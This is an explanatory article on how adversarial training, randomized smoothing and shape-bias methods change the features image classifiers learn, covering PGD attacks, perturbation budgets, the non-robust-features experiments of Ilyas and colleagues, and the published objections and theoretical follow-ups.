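# How adversarial training, smoothing and shape-bias methods change the features image classifiers learn

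## Image classifiers, their features and the ways of changing them

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps. A training algorithm uses labelled examples to set the adjustable numbers in these steps, called weights. Nobody specifies which visual signals the network should use, so it can learn any that help predict the label. In photographs of cats, these can include the cat's outline, its fur pattern, the sofa that often appears with it, and faint statistical regularities that people do not notice.

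Several training methods change which signals an image classifier relies on. Some come from security research, which aims to build classifiers that attackers cannot fool with tiny changes to an image. Others grew out of comparisons between networks and human vision. Different signals can lead to the same correct label, so accuracy is weak evidence of which signals a network uses.

### From pixels to class scores

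An image enters a network as an array of numbers, one brightness value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels comes to 150,528 values. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of research on robustness, describe the classifier as a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers that earlier layers put out, then applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum; a common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative values into zero. The results are the layer's activations. The last layer puts out one number per class, the class score or logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

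$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. All layers between the pixels and the logits are hidden layers.

Much of the research on learned visual features concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters, often 3×3, using the same weights at every position in the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. "Unit" is a looser term that can mean a whole channel, one position within it, or a single entry (a "neuron") in a layer that has no spatial grid.

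The standard convolutional design is the residual network, or ResNet. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that simply stacking more layers eventually made networks worse, even on their own training images. To fix this, they used shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output so that the block only has to learn a correction. ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, turns a 224×224 image into 64 channels of 112×112 positions, then in stages into 256 channels of 56×56, 512 of 28×28, 1,024 of 14×14 and 2,048 of 7×7. Averaging each of the last 2,048 channels over its 49 positions gives the final representation, a list of 2,048 numbers also called the "penultimate layer" or "representation layer". Each of the 1,000 class scores is a weighted sum of these numbers.

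The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16×16 pixels for a 224×224 image. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the smallest model), and the network adds a code for the patch's position. Self-attention layers then mix information between all patches, starting with the first layer. An extra vector, the class token, passes through the layers along with the patch vectors, and its last state serves as the final representation. Convolutional networks are designed to process neighbouring pixels together and to treat a pattern the same wherever it appears, but a vision transformer has to learn most of this from data.

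### Training images and validation images

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset of a larger image collection that was used for an annual recognition contest from 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), it has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. The organisers found images by entering the class names into search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each image showed the class. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Some classes are more specific than others, and 120 are dog breeds.

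CIFAR-10 is far smaller than ImageNet and takes far less computation to experiment on. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 3,072 values, about a fiftieth of the ImageNet figure above.

Training passes batches of images through the network, computes a loss that measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.4 when that probability is 0.67 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. He and colleagues repeated the step up to 600,000 times, with 256 images in each batch. A standard network is one trained this way on ordinary images, with no robustness objective.

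Validation tests the trained network, with its weights fixed, on images not used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these images that the network labels correctly, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five with the highest scores. In both datasets, the training and held-out images come from the same collection process. A signal that tracks the label only by some accident of that process will therefore help the network classify both training and held-out images.

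Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training a classifier for accuracy does not favour features people recognise, such as tails and ears, over equally predictive patterns that people cannot make out.

### Three meanings of "feature"

For Ilyas and colleagues a feature is any function that takes an image and returns a number. How furry an image is would count, and so would a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could put into words. They work with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale each feature $f$ to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

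$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an adversary has changed every image in the worst way that a set $\Delta$ of small changes allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful because it predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse the link. These definitions don't refer to a network, so a dataset can contain a feature that no network computes. The same authors later take the features that a deep network uses to be the activations of its penultimate layer. They also concede that their definition of a non-robust feature is looser than the intuition behind it, since it admits mixtures of a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.

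Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, usually use "feature" to mean something located in a layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions (any function of the input, any property that people can understand, any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron) and lean towards the last without committing to it. They treat features as directions. A layer with 2,048 activations defines a space of 2,048 dimensions, in which each image is a point and a direction is a fixed set of proportions across the units. A single unit is a direction along one axis. Because ReLU acts on each channel separately, a convolutional layer has preferred axes, and it makes sense to ask what one channel responds to. The vectors passed from layer to layer in a transformer have no preferred axes.

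Representing features as directions also lets a layer encode more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so activity along one registers partly along the others. A network can tolerate this interference if the features rarely occur together. As a result, some units respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions, and many researchers now call those directions "features" too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, autoencoder elements and circuit nodes among the things called "features", and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

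In everyday use, a feature is a visible property of an object, such as its colour or outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls this a "cue" and keeps "feature" for what a convolutional neural network (CNN) has learned. Its two main cues are texture and shape. It defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so one bottle is an object but a wall of many bottles is a texture. It defines shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette.

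Much disagreement in this field comes from switching between these meanings. For example, the claim that a network "uses texture features" could mean that texture statistics predict the labels in ImageNet, which is a fact about the images and can be true before any network is trained. It could mean that some channel in a hidden layer responds to fur or scales, even if the final layer gives that channel almost no weight. Or it could mean that the network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant". Each version needs its own evidence because none implies the next.

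The meaning of "feature" also shifts in the dispute over non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these are features at all. It applies a stricter test than correlation with a label, requiring that real features also suffice for learning good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the data-based meaning but separates out "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot of one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that such cases exist, so the dispute is partly about terminology. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses the word in two senses, adopting the formal definition but also applying the term to the information itself.

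*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses separate terms for the pattern in the input (the feature), the direction that encodes it (the feature vector) and how strongly it is present in a given image (the feature activation). For most purposes, a feature can be defined broadly as a property of the input that a network computes and can use to predict the label. A claim about only a unit, a direction or a visual cue is clearer if it uses that narrower term.

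### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. An algorithm called an attack searches for the change that most increases the classifier's error on that image. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and a norm measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

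Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 therefore lets each value change by at most four steps. In a purple pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 116 to 124, green from 60 to 68 and blue from 196 to 204. The change to one pixel is hardly visible, but the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in the image and choose the direction of each change. If every value moves by four steps, the L2 length of the change is about 6.1.

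*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robust classifiers, limits perturbations to 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet and to either 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10. Unlike an L-infinity limit, an L2 limit lets an attacker make a large change to one value by changing the others less. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over 2/255 each, or change a single value by about 127/255.

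Researchers pick perturbation budgets small enough that the true label should not change. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still gets right. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. A network is called robust if it keeps much of its accuracy within the budget. Croce and colleagues regard this kind of robustness as necessary but not sufficient, because turning a picture by a few degrees can change its pixel values far beyond any of these budgets, and people barely notice.

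### Input gradients

Training computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The input gradient comes from the same calculation with the weights held fixed, and measures how the loss, or one class score, would change if each pixel value changed slightly. It has one number per pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, interpret it as a map of the pixels that affect the loss most strongly. Many attacks step repeatedly along the gradient and bring the image back within the perturbation limit after each step.

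Some networks have perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) use this term to mean that repeatedly following the gradient of a class score turns an image into something that looks to people like that class. They let the image move an L2 distance of 40, many times the budgets above. The term has since gained other meanings. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) found that other researchers use it for gradients that only highlight the relevant parts of an image, and they count sharper-looking averaged gradient maps as a further variant.

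### Three families of intervention

Adversarial training, as Tsipras and colleagues describe it, searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on each training image, then updates the weights to reduce that loss. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, has a base classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. This majority-vote predictor is called the smoothed classifier. With Gaussian noise, it has a certified radius, a distance around the image within which its answer provably cannot change. Shape-bias methods try to raise the share of shape answers on images whose shape and texture point to different classes. The best-known method trains on Stylized-ImageNet, for which Geirhos and colleagues rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the original label.

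| Family | Change in training | Change at test time | Signal it is meant to suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The network trains on images perturbed to raise its loss as much as the budget allows | None | Signals whose link to the label a small perturbation can reverse |
| Randomized smoothing | The base classifier usually trains on images with added Gaussian noise | A vote over many noisy copies of the image | Fine detail that the noise drowns out |
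| Shape-bias methods (for example Stylized-ImageNet) | Training images carry textures that no longer match their labels | None | Local texture |

In stylization, the researcher chooses beforehand which signal to remove. Adversarial training involves no such choice. The classifier may keep using a texture that the attacker can't remove within the perturbation budget, while a contour faint enough to be erased within that budget loses its value. Smoothing uses much larger perturbations. Kaur and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which typically moves a colour value by more than 100 steps out of 255, compared with four for an ImageNet attacker. But the noise is random, whereas the attacker chooses every change.

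## How adversarial training suppresses predictive but fragile features

Adversarial training minimises the loss on images that an attack has perturbed. If the attack can reverse a feature's link to the label within the perturbation budget, putting weight on that feature raises this loss. Features whose link to the label the attack cannot reverse remain useful for prediction.

### The min-max objective

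Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small on average over images $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximisation inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every allowed perturbation $\delta$, for example all changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value. The inner maximisation describes an attacker who knows the weights and picks the worst perturbation for each image separately. The outer minimisation finds the weights that do best against this attacker. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

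If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it. In practice, training has to approximate this maximum with a search, so only features that the search manages to reverse lose their value.

### Projected gradient descent

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

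It moves every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the worst perturbation if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Networks are not linear, so the gradient a few steps away from the image can point somewhere else. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

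$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value up or down by $\alpha$, following the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
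5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2, so the attack can move a red value of 120 anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125. If the gradient is positive there, the first step raises it to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the second step would raise it to 129, so the attack clips it to 128. The other pixels have also changed, so the gradient for this value may now be negative, in which case the third step lowers it to 126. The attack updates all 3,072 values in the image together at each step. For an L2 budget, it usually takes steps of fixed length along the gradient itself and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the budget.

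To test how close PGD comes to the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The end points were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. They could not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

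After the search, the training algorithm updates the weights using the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory, justifies this shortcut because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because ReLU functions have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Seven attack steps need seven extra gradient computations per batch, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

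A weak search for adversarial perturbations can leave fragile features in place. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM's single step produces. It classified ordinary images poorly and had no robustness to PGD. Very small networks also failed when trained with PGD on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after standard training.

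The large CIFAR-10 network in Madry et al. (2017) reached 87.3% clean accuracy after adversarial training, against 95.2% after standard training. The adversarially trained network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Later methods have improved on these figures, but adversarial training still usually lowers clean accuracy.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

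Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. In this example, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the direction opposite the label, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

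An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This shifts their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the same classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature only goes from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

The most accurate classifier for this task weights each feature by the evidence it provides. On the log-odds scale, the strong feature contributes about 2.9 and the weak features together contribute about 18 in a typical example, so the weak features almost always decide the answer. This classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time on clean examples and less than 1% of the time under attack. More training data would not help, because the classifier already has the best possible clean accuracy.

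Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit for this task. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

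The limit arises because an attacked example can look exactly like a clean example of the other class. The strong feature is right and the weak ones point to the wrong class in 95% of attacked examples, while the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones point to the right class in 5% of clean examples. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart from the features. Suppose it follows the strong feature in a fraction $s$ of them. It then misclassifies $5\% \times s$ of clean examples and gets at most about $95\% \times s$ of attacked ones right. To keep clean errors to 1%, $s$ can be at most 0.2, which limits accuracy on attacked examples to about 19%.

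Adversarial training favours the strong feature over the weak ones, as a linear classifier shows. The classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and sums the results. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of the correct class by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. One unit of weight on a weak feature raises the average score of the correct class by 0.03 but lets the attacker lower it by 0.06. One unit on the strong feature raises it by 0.90 and also lets the attacker lower it by 0.06. Under attack, weight on weak features therefore lowers the average score however many of them there are, because the gains and losses both add up across features.

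Tsipras and colleagues proved a version of this for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. They assumed slightly stronger weak features (a mean of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 here) and a strong feature that is right at most 97.5% of the time. Minimising the ordinary loss then gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives accuracy $p$ on both clean and attacked examples, for any budget below 1. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Standard training put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, with somewhat lower clean accuracy.

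### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues generalised this contrast in their definitions of useful, robustly useful and non-robust features, which compare a feature's correlation with the label before and after the worst allowed perturbation. In the example above, with a budget of 0.06 and every feature scaled to variance one, the correlations are:

| Feature | Correlation with the label | Under the worst perturbation |
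|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The average is the most useful feature in the table and the most harmful under attack. Standard training rewards only the correlations in the middle column, so it favours the average.

In this example a fragile feature loses all its weight, but suppression can also be gradual. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes of points drawn from normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The best classifier gives each direction a weight proportional to its mean divided by its variance. A direction with a small mean and a very small variance therefore gets a large weight, although a small perturbation can reverse it. Under an L2 attacker, robust training leaves the estimated means unchanged but inflates the variance $\sigma^2$ of each independent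 direction to

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows. For $\lambda = 10$, a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.14 and a variance of 1 becomes about 1.19. The weight on the low-variance direction falls to about a fourteenth, while the other loses only a sixth. Robust training also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line between the class means. Ilyas and colleagues proved these results for a slightly simplified version of the training problem.

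Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. For some distributions, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with standard losses still produces an accurate, fragile one.

### Testing the idea on real images

Tsipras and colleagues could list the features in their task, but nobody can do that for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set that each contained, as far as possible, only one kind of feature. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the original test images.

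To build a "robustified" set, they trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they then picked another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until its penultimate-layer activations in the robust network nearly matched the original's. They gave the resulting image the original's label. Any feature that the robust network did not use should come from the random starting image and so have no link to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. Finally, they gave new networks standard training on each set.

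| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified images, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control images, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained on the robustified images became considerably robust without adversarial training, while one trained on the control images gained no robustness. This supports the view that robustness depends partly on which predictive features the data contain. But under attack at the larger perturbation budget, the network trained on robustified images had less than a third of the adversarially trained network's accuracy.

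*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports weaker results from a similar test with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Networks trained on robustified images kept about 19% accuracy at the L2 budget of 0.5, close to the earlier figure. Accuracy was only 3.5% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 when the robustified images were built from an L-infinity-robust network. Removing fragile features from the training images therefore protects a network far less than adversarial training does.

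In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. They took each training image, chose a target class, and used PGD to perturb the image within an L2 budget of 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to the target, then changed its label to the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They made one version with randomly chosen targets and another in which the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat got the label "deer".

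| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Its perturbations had an L2 budget of 3, and the test images were unperturbed and correctly labeled.

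The fixed-target result is more striking, although its accuracy is lower. In that training set, every cat picture is labelled "deer", so a network that learned only from what people can see would call test cats deer and score close to 0%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Only the perturbation links the cat picture to deer, yet the trained network labelled 43.7% of real test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class.

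This may also explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning a perturbation made for one network also fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often perturbations made for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of that architecture.

### Objections to the relabelled datasets

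In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments, mostly about how to interpret the results. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling experiments.

Perturbations might contain traces of robust features as well as non-robust ones. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by up to 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first. But the attack raises the feature by 0.1 when the new label is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the new label is "dog". This creates a weak correlation that a network can learn and then apply to real cats and dogs.

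Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could matter by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because more complex robust features might leak more. With the fixed-target images it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because each robust feature in that dataset starts out strongly linked to the wrong label and a small perturbation cannot overturn the link. The 63.3% result is therefore partly due to robust features, but this objection does not apply to the 43.7% result.

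Another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), concerns the definition of non-robust features. Goh looked for them in the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 by breaking the images down into simple patterns, from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were both less useful and less robust, and no single pattern was highly useful yet fragile. Adding up many fragile patterns did produce a useful but fragile feature, much as averaging does in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. But mixing one useful, robust pattern with one useless, fragile pattern also produced one, and that kind of mixture does little to explain what makes images fragile.

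In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures as an explanation. An attack on a mixed feature would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on these images would do badly on the test set.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new network can use. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it looked for perturbations that fooled one ResNet-18 but left ten other ResNet-18s correct. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both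 kinds:

| Perturbations in the fixed-target training set | Test accuracy with correct labels | Test accuracy with labels shifted by one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The network trained on images with non-transferring perturbations learned from the visible content, so it classified cats as deer. The fooled network's errors on these images therefore came from quirks of its own weights.

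Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features in any reasonable sense. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier separates black from white robustly even at an L-infinity budget of 0.9. But a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, changed its prediction for almost every test image at a budget of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

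Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing flaws such as overfitting will not remove all of them. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this, but they mean that a successful attack on a network is not enough to show that the network relies on a non-robust feature of the data. An attack that also transfers to other networks is better evidence.

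Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not needed. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18, to 63.1% test accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the wrong labels contain information about the first network and the new network recovers part of what the first one had learned. For instance, if the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog", the second network can learn that association from the label.

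Engstrom and colleagues replied that passing features from one network to another is what they had proposed. The experiments also differ in where their labels came from. Wallace's labels came from the first network and so carried information about it. The labels in the fixed-target set follow a rule that doesn't depend on any network, so information about the first network can only come from the perturbations. Wallace's experiment shows that a network can learn correct labels from wrong ones without any perturbation, but it doesn't explain the fixed-target result.

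The most serious challenge came later, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, which tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. Self-supervised methods learn from images without labels, for example by matching two altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, or removing noise as diffusion models do. The researchers used these methods to train networks on a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10, built with the layer-matching procedure described above. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

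On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across supervised learning and the three self-supervised methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller ImageNet variant with 200 classes, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.65 under supervised learning but below 0.15 under contrastive learning and diffusion. Robust features stayed above 0.75 in all three cases. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks.

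The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, which is a reason not to treat them as a general description of what is in an image. It does not show that supervised classifiers ignore them, which is what matters here because adversarial training usually starts from the same labelled images and the same loss. The non-robust images also came from a supervised network, so they contain the patterns that supervised training picks out. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (2026) still uses the idea, arguing that non-robust features expose training images to reconstruction attacks.

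### Why standard training learns the fragile features first

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, ignoring the weak features lowers accuracy, so standard training uses them, as expected. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) proved that, in a simplified model of images and networks, standard training also learns fragile features when robust ones would work just as well.

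In their model, an image consists of many patches. Each class has one robust and one non-robust feature, which are directions in the space of patch values, all at right angles to each other. Each patch contains one of the two features of the image's class plus random noise. The robust feature is strong but sparse, appearing in only a few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature is weak but dense, appearing in many patches and hardly distinguishable from noise, like a faint fur texture. The attacker's L-infinity budget is about as large as the weak feature's strength and far smaller than the strong feature's.

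The two-layer network applies a set of filters to every patch and sums the results. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU, which grows with the cube of its input near zero. Li and Li showed that some weight settings classify almost perfectly using only robust features, and others do so using only non-robust features. Both kinds have almost no ordinary loss, so the loss alone does not determine which kind training reaches.

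The difference lies in how fast the features grow from small random weights. Let $A$ measure how strongly a filter responds to its class's robust feature, and $B$ how strongly it responds to the non-robust one. Early in standard training, one gradient step changes them approximately as follows, where $c$ is a small constant, $\alpha_p$ is the strength of the robust feature in patch $p$, and $\beta_p$ is the strength of the non-robust one:

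$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^2 \sum_p \alpha_p^3 \qquad\qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2 \sum_p \beta_p^3$$

The feature with the larger sum grows faster. In one of Li and Li's simulations, an image had one patch with a robust feature of strength 2 and 15 patches with non-robust features of strength 1. The sums are $2^3 = 8$ for the robust feature and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$ for the non-robust one, so $B$ grows faster than $A$. Once the network classifies the training images correctly with the non-robust feature, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so $A$ stays small.

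Li and Li proved that standard training on such data produces a network with nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The perturbation that fools the network replaces the weak feature of the true class with the weak feature of another class. It does not depend on the particular weights, so the same perturbation would fool any network that had learned these features. This fits the observation that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

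In adversarial training, the attack shrinks each feature before each weight update. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, a full-strength attack can completely cancel a non-robust feature of strength 1, so $B$ stops growing. It can only reduce the robust feature from 2 to 0.8. The robust sum falls from 8 to about 0.5, but $A$ continues to grow and eventually overtakes $B$. Li and Li proved that the trained network then classifies nearly all test images correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robustness improves with almost no loss of clean accuracy because the robust feature is sufficient on its own in this model.

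The change happens in two phases. At first, the weights and input gradients are tiny and the attack barely alters the images, so the network learns the non-robust feature much as it does in standard training. When $B$ is large enough, the attack reaches full strength and growth shifts to the robust feature. In the simulation, this happened after about 150 passes through the data. Until then, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

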